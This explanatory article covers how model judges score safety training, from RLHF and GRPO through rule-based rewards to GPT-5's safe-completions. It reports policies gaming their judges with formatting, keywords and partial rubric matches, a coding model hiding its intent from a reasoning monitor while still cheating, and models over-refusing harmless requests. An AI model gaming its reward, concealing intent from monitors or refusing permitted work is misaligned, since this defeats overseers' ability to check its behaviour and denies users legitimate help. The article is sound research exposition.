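# Learned judges in AI safety training and how models game them

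## Why model judges replaced human labels and fixed reward models

Safety training adjusts a language model, called the policy, so that it declines harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. Each of the policy's answers needs a score, and AI developers increasingly get that score from a second model, the judge. A judge costs far less than human labellers and can be given new instructions in plain language, but it makes mistakes, and training pushes the policy towards answers that the judge scores higher than they deserve. This is called judge gaming.

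Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, accidentally found a case of a model gaming its judge while comparing 16 training runs (four models, each with four mixes of training tasks). Fifteen runs looked normal. The other trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o comparing each answer to the right one. Su also tracked the model's answers on SimpleQA, a quiz not used in training. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o marked about 5% of the quiz answers correct. Within a few hundred more steps, this rose to about 95%.

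The answers had become longer, with headers, bullet points, bold text and often a made-up section headed "Key context", but they had not become more accurate. On a fixed sample of 150 quiz questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers. Only 6.7% of all the answers contained the reference answer, and about 85% of the accepted ones did not contain it. Su does not explain why the acceptance rate on this sample was 31.3% when the training curve had reached 95%.

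To check that style was the cause, Su had GPT-4o reformat answers without altering their content, then had them judged again. The original Qwen3-4B's quiz score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. So the judge was already overrating formatting before training began, and in one of 16 runs the model happened to learn to exploit this. Su later replaced the long judge prompt, full of worked examples, with a five-line one and has not seen the problem since. This is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed the problem, because the new judge also ran with less randomness and the old one had failed in only one run.

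### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Judges like Su's do a job that people used to do indirectly. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. Training then continued in a loop of four steps.

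1. The model writes between four and nine answers to the same prompt.
2. A contractor ranks them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.
3. A reward model learns from the comparisons to give each answer a single number. Training adjusts it so that the preferred answer in each pair gets the higher number. The gap between two scores stands for the odds that a person would prefer one answer: a gap of 1 means about a 73% chance.
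4. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from where it started.

People take part only in the first stage and in step 2. The reward model is fixed, meaning that it doesn't change while the policy trains against it in step 4. The team could collect new comparisons between rounds, but most of its comparisons came from models that had not yet been through step 4.

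Many of the newer systems replace PPO with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO needs an extra model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO drops that model. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and uses the group's own average as the yardstick:

$$\text{advantage of an answer} = \frac{\text{its score} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

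Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a judge marks eight answers 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) and accepts four, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the accepted answers get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. If it accepts only one, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so that answer gets about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. If all eight get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

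The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups of answers that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. This can amplify judge gaming. Suppose the policy answers a question wrongly eight times, and the judge marks one of those answers as right because of its formatting. That answer becomes one of the most strongly reinforced in the batch. Something like this may explain the long flat stretch and sudden jump in Su's run, although Su did not test it.

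### The case against human labels

Training produces too many answers for humans to score. The *DeepSeekMath* run used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so a single pass over the questions would produce more than nine million answers. The scoring therefore has to be done by a model, either a reward model trained on a fixed set of human comparisons or a judge that follows written instructions. Most arguments for the judge concern the drawbacks of relying on that fixed set.

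Human labelling is expensive. *Metric Match* (2026), a study of how to check judges with few human labels, cites rates of up to $500 an hour for expert oncologists, on tasks that can take several hours. Safety labelling is usually cheaper, but the labels go out of date. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a main reason for OpenAI's move to model grading. Safety guidelines change as models improve and users find new uses for them, and each change can require developers to relabel old data or collect new data, whereas with a model judge they edit the prompt.

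Labellers also read the same instructions differently. Ouyang and colleagues screened and trained their contractors, and pairs of them still agreed only 72.6% of the time. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three causes. Some labellers misread the task, for example by marking an exchange unsafe because the user's request was harmful when the instructions asked only about the reply. Some face wording that leaves the matter open: a ban on "offensive language" does not settle whether an answer may quote a slur in order to teach about it. And some simply disagree about what counts as harm. Majority voting, the usual fix, treats all three alike. (Mu and colleagues add a case where loose instructions led labellers to favour a US hotline number in answers about self-harm, wherever the user lived.)

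A model judge reads the same open-ended sentence, so the ambiguity remains. Oesterling and colleagues note that language models used as annotators disagree with one another as people do. But using a judge gives the developer one reading, applied consistently. GPT-4o gave 95–97% of the answers in Su's odd run the same grade in all five repeat gradings, but most of the answers it accepted were wrong.

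The last argument is that answers have become too long and complex for people to rate well. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, raters take length as a sign of thoroughness, the reward model learns the same bias, and the policy learns to pad its answers. This is a good reason to distrust human labels on long answers, but it is weaker support for judges, whose known biases also include a preference for wordy answers, according to another survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

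### Over-optimization of a fixed reward model

The case against fixed reward models rests largely on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how long a policy can train against an imperfect reward model before the policy gets worse. Asking people at every point would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then trained the policy against a proxy while the gold model separately scored the policy's answers.

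The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from its starting point. For reinforcement learning this curve fitted well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises early on, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it then declines. The score peaks where the slope is zero, at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance, the curve is back to zero and the policy has lost everything it gained. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which makes the peak higher and moves it further out.

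Gao and colleagues attributed the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any that the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy would learn to reward length. The policy would then write longer and longer answers, and the proxy would keep rewarding the extra length after it stopped helping. Random error alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were just the gold score plus random error, selecting for high proxy scores would partly select for lucky errors, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but under fairly mild assumptions it would still rise. Gao and colleagues expected unfamiliar answers to be the main cause but did not isolate their effect, though the smaller $\beta$ of larger proxies is consistent with it. They also warned that their policies were too weak to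 manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern and filled in what Gao and colleagues could not fit. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived the early square-root rise from a simple model of picking the best of many random draws with noisy information. They then added the number of comparisons the proxy learns from, $M$, again using a large reward model in place of people, and found that the best achievable gain grows very slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak by only about 40%. A plain $\log M$ fits their data almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. If the same holds for human labels, which they did not test, buying more of them is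 a poor way to counter over-optimization.

Another remedy is to score each answer with several reward models, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed. Later tests showed that this reduces over-optimization but does not eliminate it. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers addresses the cause more directly. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this with small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Keeping the comparisons from every earlier round worked best, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimization remained in every variant. TriPlay-RL, which trains its judge alongside an attacker and a defender, is based on the stronger claim that no fixed judge can remain effective.

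The early rise in true performance is the part of the 2022 picture that has held up least well. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a GRPO run on legal reasoning, the proxy reward improved from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 while accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.333 on a small test set of 84 questions. The policy had barely moved by the KL measure. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics against frozen judges that could not see the right answer. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.69 to 0.90, while true accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.59. The same policy could have improved, since its accuracy rose by about five points when Wang rewarded it for correct answers instead. Developers who plan to stop training when true performance peaks may therefore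 not see an early improvement at all.

### Kinds of judge

The term "judge" covers several different kinds of model. A classifier learns from labelled examples to output one of a few labels, such as harmful or harmless, often with a probability. It is fast, but changing its standard usually means retraining it. A prompted language model, such as GPT-4o in Su's run, is a general-purpose model given grading instructions, which can be rewritten to change the standard. A reasoning judge writes out an analysis before giving a verdict.

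A judge's accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares creative-writing judges that write out their reasoning with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating from a separate, larger model. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the result.

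A co-trained judge, which the developer updates during the policy's training, can take any of these forms. *DeepSeekMath* described an early, similar method in its iterative version of GRPO, which kept retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers, mixed with 10% of older data. A reference judge measures the policy but never supplies its reward, like the gold model in Gao and colleagues' work. Its verdicts are harder to game because the policy isn't rewarded for satisfying it, but a reference judge that shares the training judge's weaknesses will miss the same errors.

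### Measuring a judge

Researchers evaluate a safety judge by comparing its labels with labels they trust, usually human ones. Precision is the share of answers the judge labels harmful that are actually harmful, so a false alarm (a harmless answer labelled harmful) lowers it. Recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmful, so a miss (a harmful answer labelled safe) lowers it.

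Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful. A judge labels 120 as harmful and is right about 80 of them, so its precision is 80/120, or 67%, and its recall is 80/100, or 80%. It agrees with the trusted labels on 940 answers, but high agreement can be misleading when most answers are harmless. A judge that passed every answer would agree on 900 without catching any of the harmful ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It asks how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judge achieves:

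$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if both sides handed out their labels at random in the same proportions. In the example $p_e$ is 0.804 and kappa is 0.69. For the judge that passes everything, kappa is 0. Real safety judges often land somewhat lower. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one human rater and an automated judge agreed on 72 of 105 answers, or 68.6%, for a kappa of 0.564. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports 0.64 between GPT-4o and human annotators on answers in South Asian languages. Neither number says which side was wrong when they disagreed.

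### Gaming and drift

All these measures describe a judge's performance on one set of answers, but the answers change during training. Judge drift is a change over time in a judge's accuracy or standard, either because the answers it sees have changed or because someone has updated the judge. In Wang's experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the judge's weights were frozen, yet it accepted 36% of wrong answers at first and 78% late in training.

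That was drift and gaming at once, since the policy was moving towards the answers that the judge got wrong. A policy can game a judge without planning to. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that found a judge's sensitivity to certain keywords, although nothing in its history pointed to it, because copying the keywords was an easier way to score highly than doing the task well. Drift can also happen without gaming. If users start sending requests in a new language, a judge may make more errors in both directions without any pressure from training. A co-trained judge can also drift through its own updates. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes self-evaluation in which errors build up until the judge labels every answer correct.

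One way to tell these apart is to have the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of answers with trusted labels. If its verdicts on that set change, the judge has changed. If they hold steady while its accuracy on new answers falls, the answers have changed, and the next step is to check the direction of the errors. Misses or wrong acceptances suggest gaming when they are concentrated in one style of answer and the policy is producing more and more of that style.

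## OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took the first large step from human safety labels to a model judge. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harmfulness. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but their only input on harmlessness was a "constitution" of 16 short principles.

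Anthropic's training has two stages. In the first, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer in light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. A fresh model learns to imitate the rewrites and becomes the policy. In the second stage, the policy writes two answers to each harmful request, and another model receives the pair as a multiple-choice question together with one principle. One principle, for example, is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities this model gives the two options become the label. Anthropic produced 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a reward model on both sets. The policy then trained against that reward model, as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

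Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and it almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Anthropic told these crowdworkers to prefer a reasoned objection to an evasion but had not told the people who labelled the older training data to do so.

With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock comfort ("you are valid, valued, and cared for") to most of its replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues treated this as over-optimization of the reward model. They rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, though they judged this only by reading samples.

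### What gets lost in the reward model

In Constitutional AI, one model chooses between responses using written principles. A separate reward model, trained on those choices and not on the principles themselves, scores the policy during training. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI objected that a principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the definition of harm to the model, whereas a company with a product needs to specify which requests to refuse and in what tone. They also objected that a reward model learns a rule only if its training comparisons contain enough examples of people or models applying it.

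OpenAI ran into the second problem with human labels when, after the first training run on its human safety data, the policy refused every harmless request in the test set. The labels may have been fine, but only a third of the harmless requests came with an example of a bad refusal, so the data held three times as many good refusals as bad ones. As a result, the reward model scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer, even though the safety data made up just 1% of its training comparisons. To fix this, the researchers replaced one answer to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50.

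A judge that scores answers during training avoids this failure because it can lower the reward whenever the policy refuses a harmless request, however rare such refusals were in any earlier dataset. Training a reward model can still work, though. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a model rate each pair of answers on the five most informative of 100 safety rules. In January 2025, a reward model trained on those ratings ranked first for safety on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

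### Policies, propositions and rules

OpenAI had already used a simpler judge for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a GPT-4 classifier that followed a rubric, for example to sort answers into four groups: refusals in the right style, refusals in the wrong style, answers with disallowed content, and safe answers that did not refuse. OpenAI used the result as an extra reward. The 2024 method breaks that one decision into many smaller ones.

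The method starts from two documents. The content policy sorts users' requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy gives each category one of three target responses. A hard refusal, for something like a request for malware, contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for someone who talks of suicide, acknowledges the person's feelings and encourages them to seek help, but withholds any method. The third response, compliance, is for ordinary requests and boundary cases, such as classifying a hateful text or summarising a news report about a crime.

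The researchers then wrote 21 propositions, which are statements about an answer that are either true or false. What a proposition means for the ranking depends on the target response:

| Proposition | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | Required | Not used | Reward only |
| States inability to comply | Required | Desired | Reward only |
| Judges the user | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Reward only |
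| Encourages professional help | Undesired | Required | Reward only |
| Provides resources, such as links | Not used | Undesired | Not used |
| Answers the request fully | Unacceptable | Not used | Desired |
| Contains disallowed content | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |

"Reward only" means that the proposition can affect the score but is not used in the ranking rules. Those rules sort each answer into one of five classes: ideal, acceptable but with stylistic flaws, unacceptable, illogical, or containing disallowed content.

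The self-harm category shows why OpenAI wanted such detailed rules. Some labellers had favoured answers that gave the US hotline number. Under the rules, a soft refusal should encourage the user to seek help without listing resources, so those answers are less than ideal. The rule is open to dispute because it also counts against answers that give the right number for the user.

### From yes or no to a reward

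To score an answer, the judge reads the request, the answer and a prompt about one proposition, with worked examples, and must reply "yes" or "no". The method uses the probability that the judge gives to "yes", so an uncertain "yes" at 0.6 counts for less than a confident one at 0.99. It also multiplies the relevant probabilities together and rescales the results to get a probability for each of the five classes. Both sets of probabilities are used as features, with 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

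The judge was a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, because it labelled disallowed content with higher precision. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) later used an uncensored judge because models with thorough safety training often refuse to assess harmful text.

The total reward adds a weighted sum of the features to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

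$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $p$ is the request, $c$ the answer, $R_{\text{rm}}$ the helpfulness score, $\phi_i$ a feature and $w_i$ its weight. Suppose a user asks for malware, which calls for a hard refusal. With four features and invented numbers, a polite refusal and a compliant answer would score as follows:

| | Weight | Refusal: P(yes) | Refusal: points | Compliant: P(yes) | Compliant: points |
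|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology | +0.5 | 0.95 | +0.475 | 0.02 | +0.010 |
| States inability | +1.0 | 0.98 | +0.980 | 0.01 | +0.010 |
| Judges the user | −1.0 | 0.05 | −0.050 | 0.02 | −0.020 |
| Disallowed content | −3.0 | 0.01 | −0.030 | 0.96 | −2.880 |
| Sum of features | | | +1.375 | | −2.880 |
| Helpfulness score | | | +0.200 | | +1.500 |
| Total reward | | | **+1.575** | | **−1.380** |

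On helpfulness alone the malware would have won by 1.3 points. With the rules added, it loses by almost 3.

Nobody has to pick the real weights by hand. For each of about 6,700 requests, OpenAI had a model write four answers of known quality. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these could be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with disallowed content. A fitting procedure then looks for weights that put the answers in the right order, using this penalty for every pair in which $c_a$ should beat $c_b$:

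$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\right)$$

The penalty is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. In the invented example, a refusal identical to the polite one except that it scolds the user might have a probability of 0.9 on "judges the user". Its total would be 0.725, which is 0.85 below the polite refusal's. The order is right, but the lead is 0.15 short of 1 point, so the penalty is 0.15 and the fitting would make the weight on judging the user more negative. With so few weights, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 requests per category are enough.

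Because the helpfulness and safety scores are added, a high enough helpfulness score can still outweigh a safety penalty. The fitted weights guard against this only for answers that resemble the synthetic ones used to fit them. OpenAI's later safe-completions method addresses this weakness by multiplying the two scores.

Errors can also enter before the judge scores anything, because software decided which target response each training request called for. Human labellers agreed with it on 90% of the requests it marked for hard refusal but only 85% of those it marked for compliance. Where the software was mistaken, even a perfect judge would have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

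### How the judge was checked

The researchers labelled 518 synthetic answers, proposition by proposition, and compared the judge's verdicts with their own. They tried four sizes of judge. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the others used roughly 0.001%, 0.1% and 0.5% of its effective training compute. From smallest to largest, the judges' mean accuracy was 43.8%, 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6%.

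The smallest judge did worse than random guessing, which gets a yes/no question right half the time. The averages also hide some questions on which a smaller judge beat a larger one. In judging whether an answer states an inability to comply, the second-smallest judge was right 94% of the time and the next size up only 29%. The largest judge did well on almost every question, with 97% accuracy on disallowed content, but was only 83% accurate on whether an answer fully complies. Its overall score may be slightly too high, because the researchers had tuned the judge's prompts by hand on the same 518 answers.

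When a smaller judge supplied the reward, the trained policy stayed about as safe but refused more harmless requests. With the smallest judge, the total reward also ranked a worse answer above the ideal one more often for harmless requests (33% of comparisons) than for requests that called for a hard refusal (5%). A developer who uses a smaller judge to save money and tests only for harmful answers could easily miss the extra refusals.

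### Results

OpenAI compared three large models: one trained only for helpfulness, one also trained on human safety labels (with the refusal problem repaired), and one trained with the rules. Researchers on the team rated the answers without knowing which model produced them.

| Training | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
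| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 usually combines precision and recall, but here it is the harmonic mean of the two percentages in the table, $2ab/(a+b)$, which is low if either one is low. The rule-trained model has the highest F1 because it does well on both. Human labels produced the safest model, but it refused 15% of harmless requests, compared with 3% for the rule-trained model.

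The rule-trained model's lead over the helpfulness-only model, 97.1 to 95.8, is not much larger than the standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. But the test also understates how unsafe the helpfulness-only model was. The safety percentage as defined covers answers to all 353 test requests, 283 of which were harmless, so a model that went along with every harmful request could still score about 80%. On 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, 69% of the helpfulness-only model's answers were free of disallowed content, compared with 96% for the rule-trained model and 99.8% for the model trained with human labels.

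XSTest, a public test of over-refusal, contains harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. The rule-trained model refused 0.5% of 198 such questions, while the model trained on human-labelled data refused 4.5%. When OpenAI added the rules to a reward model that already favoured refusal, over-refusals in a medium-sized policy fell by 16 percentage points.

The rules are useful mainly because they reduce over-refusal and human labour. They did not beat the full set of human labels on safety. When the researchers cut the human data to 518 answers, the number the rules had needed, the resulting model did worse than the rule-trained one on both safety and over-refusal, although different people had labelled the two sets.

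### Limits, and the question of gaming

The method suits behaviour that people can describe in separate, easily checked statements, such as whether a response contains an apology. Mu and colleagues concede that the quality of an essay is much harder to describe this way. They suggest leaving such qualities to a reward model trained on human preferences and using rules for specific demands, such as avoiding slang. They also warn that getting the safety signal from a model instead of people reduces human supervision and may magnify the model's biases.

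The judge stays fixed throughout training. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company's summary of the method, calls it "a fixed language model" and says that OpenAI has used such rewards since the launch of GPT-4. Developers can edit the rules between runs, but any blind spot in the judge lasts for the whole run, and the policy has that long to find it.

The paper has very little evidence on whether a policy found an error in the judge that it could exploit. It mentions reward hacking once, and attributes it to the faulty reward model that scored needless refusals so highly. It does not track the judge's accuracy as the policy changes, and the 518 labelled answers did not come from the policy in training. The researchers do acknowledge that their automated safety tests used the same judge that had supplied the reward, so the same errors could affect both.

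On the WildChat requests, the training judge passed 96.0% of the rule-trained model's answers, OpenAI's moderation model 95.9% and Meta's Llama Guard 2 95.2%. This is some evidence that the policy had not learned to exploit its own judge, since it should then have scored clearly better with that judge than with the others. However, all three could miss the same faults, and the moderation model had helped to filter the training data. The optimization pressure was also light, because training used each safety request only once. Problems can appear late in training, as in Su's experiment with GPT-4o as the judge, where nothing looked wrong for the first 400 steps.

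### Rubric-based rewards

By 2025 other researchers were applying the same idea well beyond refusals, under the name "rubrics". *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces this work back to Constitutional AI. A constitution applies the same criteria to every request, whereas many newer systems generate a new list for each one.

*QA-LIGN* takes an approach between the two. Dineen and colleagues had language models expand three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) into 167 fixed questions. The reward for an answer is the lower of its harmlessness score and the average of all three scores, so a high helpfulness score cannot make up for a harmful answer.

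*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) went further, using 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each question in medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's answers during GRPO training. The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a medical test, than a policy whose judge simply rated answers from 1 to 10. A generic list of criteria for every question did worse because it missed what mattered in each case.

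Rubrics have since returned to safety training, this time for agents, which are models that act through software tools. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, its final reply and its helpfulness. Ordinary code checks every criterion except whether the agent refused, so a judge has much less to get wrong. Training with these scores cut the small model Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 26.0% when a general safety classifier supplied the reward. With the larger Qwen3-14B, the advantage over the classifier shrank to about three percentage points. Even with most criteria checked by code, the reward needed a penalty for leaving out the written reasoning, because the policy could otherwise skip it as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria.

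Splitting a judgement into small questions does not stop a policy from gaming the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science rubrics and had three stronger models recheck the results. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share in medicine rose from 39% to 65% over the run. With GPT-OSS-120B, a much better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, which is an argument for propositions as narrow as OpenAI's.

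A stronger judge could not make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained policy's answers when they used the rubric and the original model's answers when they did not. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate and less concise.

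## Safe-completions in GPT-5

OpenAI's rule-based rewards had a judge check each answer against short yes-or-no propositions. For o1 and o3, reasoning models that write out their thinking before they answer, OpenAI gave the judge the safety rules themselves. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this method, which has four training steps. Both the model being trained and the judge use a written safety specification that explains in plain language how to handle each category of request.

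1. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives a request together with the relevant part of the specification, reasons about how the rules apply, and answers.
3. The judge, which also has the specification, picks out the good examples. OpenAI removes the specification from the prompts and trains the model to imitate what is left, so the model has to learn the rules by heart.
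4. In reinforcement learning, the same judge scores the policy's new answers against the specification.

Nobody labels answers by hand at any step. The model that supplies the reward takes the rules as input, unlike the reward model in Constitutional AI.

### What the judge sees of the reasoning

The judge sees the policy's written reasoning in step 3, but only the request and the final answer in step 4. *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer by the AI course provider BlueDot, says the reasoning is withheld in step 4 because a policy penalised for "bad thoughts" may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and still do the bad thing. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to pupils whose history teacher graded their reflections on how they had done their homework. They all described careful research but had actually used Wikipedia.

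Experiments support this worry. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a coding model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning learned to hide its intent while it kept cheating. They warned that imitation training like step 3 might also make reasoning less revealing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes the reasoning as "a private space" that reinforcement learning does not punish.

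However, hiding the reasoning from the judge gives only partial protection. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares models trained on correct and flawed rewards. The flawed reward, though applied only to the output, made the reasoning less useful for spotting misbehaviour. So a judge that never reads the reasoning can still make it less useful for this by scoring answers wrongly. Without the reasoning, the judge also can't tell an honest mistake from a deliberate attempt to get round a rule.

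### From judging the request to judging the answer

Deliberative alignment still taught the policy to choose between complying and refusing, and the choice depended heavily on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this goes wrong. The researchers asked o3 for the electrical details needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered in full when they phrased the request as a dry engineering problem, but refused in one line when they asked for the same information more bluntly. Someone planning a fireworks display could have written either request.

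Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, focuses mainly on whether the answer is safe. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. Under the old version, models had to refuse when a request sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The new one forbids answers that would make a harmful act materially easier, for example through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting or someone's private data. A model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. Intent still matters in one case. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even if the information would normally be allowed.

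The imitation stage teaches the policy to choose one of three response modes:

- A direct answer deals fully with a harmless request.
- A safe-completion gives general guidance without operational detail, when the rules restrict the content but don't ban it outright.
- A refusal with redirection politely declines, gives a brief reason and offers constructive alternatives.

The last two can be hard to tell apart. When asked the dry version of the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 declined to give any numbers, but it named the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

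Under safe-completion training, a bare refusal of a request for something like malware gets a low score because it doesn't help the user. OpenAI's earlier rule-based rewards treated that kind of refusal as ideal.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

During reinforcement learning, two judges score each answer, and both see only the request and the final answer. The safety score, $s$, is 1 if the answer fully follows the content policy and 0 if it breaks the policy severely or definitely. Values in between are for borderline, less serious violations. The helpfulness score, $h$, also runs from 0 to 1, and an answer can earn a high score in either of two ways. Direct helpfulness means doing what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness means serving the user's underlying goals or well-being, for example through safer alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product:

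$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose a user asks how to get into an old email account without the password. It may be the user's own account or somebody else's. With invented scores, four possible answers would compare like this:

| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method for breaking into any such account | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal to explain a break-in, with help using the official recovery process | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
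| Help with recovery, plus slightly too much about its weak points | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores ranks the useful refusal first. With the helpfulness score alone, the break-in method would rank first. The two refusals would tie on safety alone, so training would not push the policy toward the useful one.

The rule-based rewards added the scores, whereas safe-completions multiplies them. Multiplying stops helpfulness from outweighing a safety penalty when $s$ is 0, but not when $s$ is intermediate. The slightly too detailed answer gets a reward of 0.45, more than four times that of the bare refusal. Yuan and colleagues don't name their training algorithm, but GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average, which is 0.29 here, so training on these four answers with GRPO would make the too-detailed one more likely. It would become less likely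 only once the policy's other answers had raised the average above 0.45.

The scale also stops at zero, so a definite but limited violation and a catastrophic one can both get $s = 0$, and neither receives much less reward than a bare refusal. The reward therefore strongly favors being useful within the rules, but only weakly favors a useless refusal over a dangerous answer.

### The automated results

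Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the matched pair resemble o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, and differ only in their safety training, which was refusal training for one and safe-completion training for the other. The models in the production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5), also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

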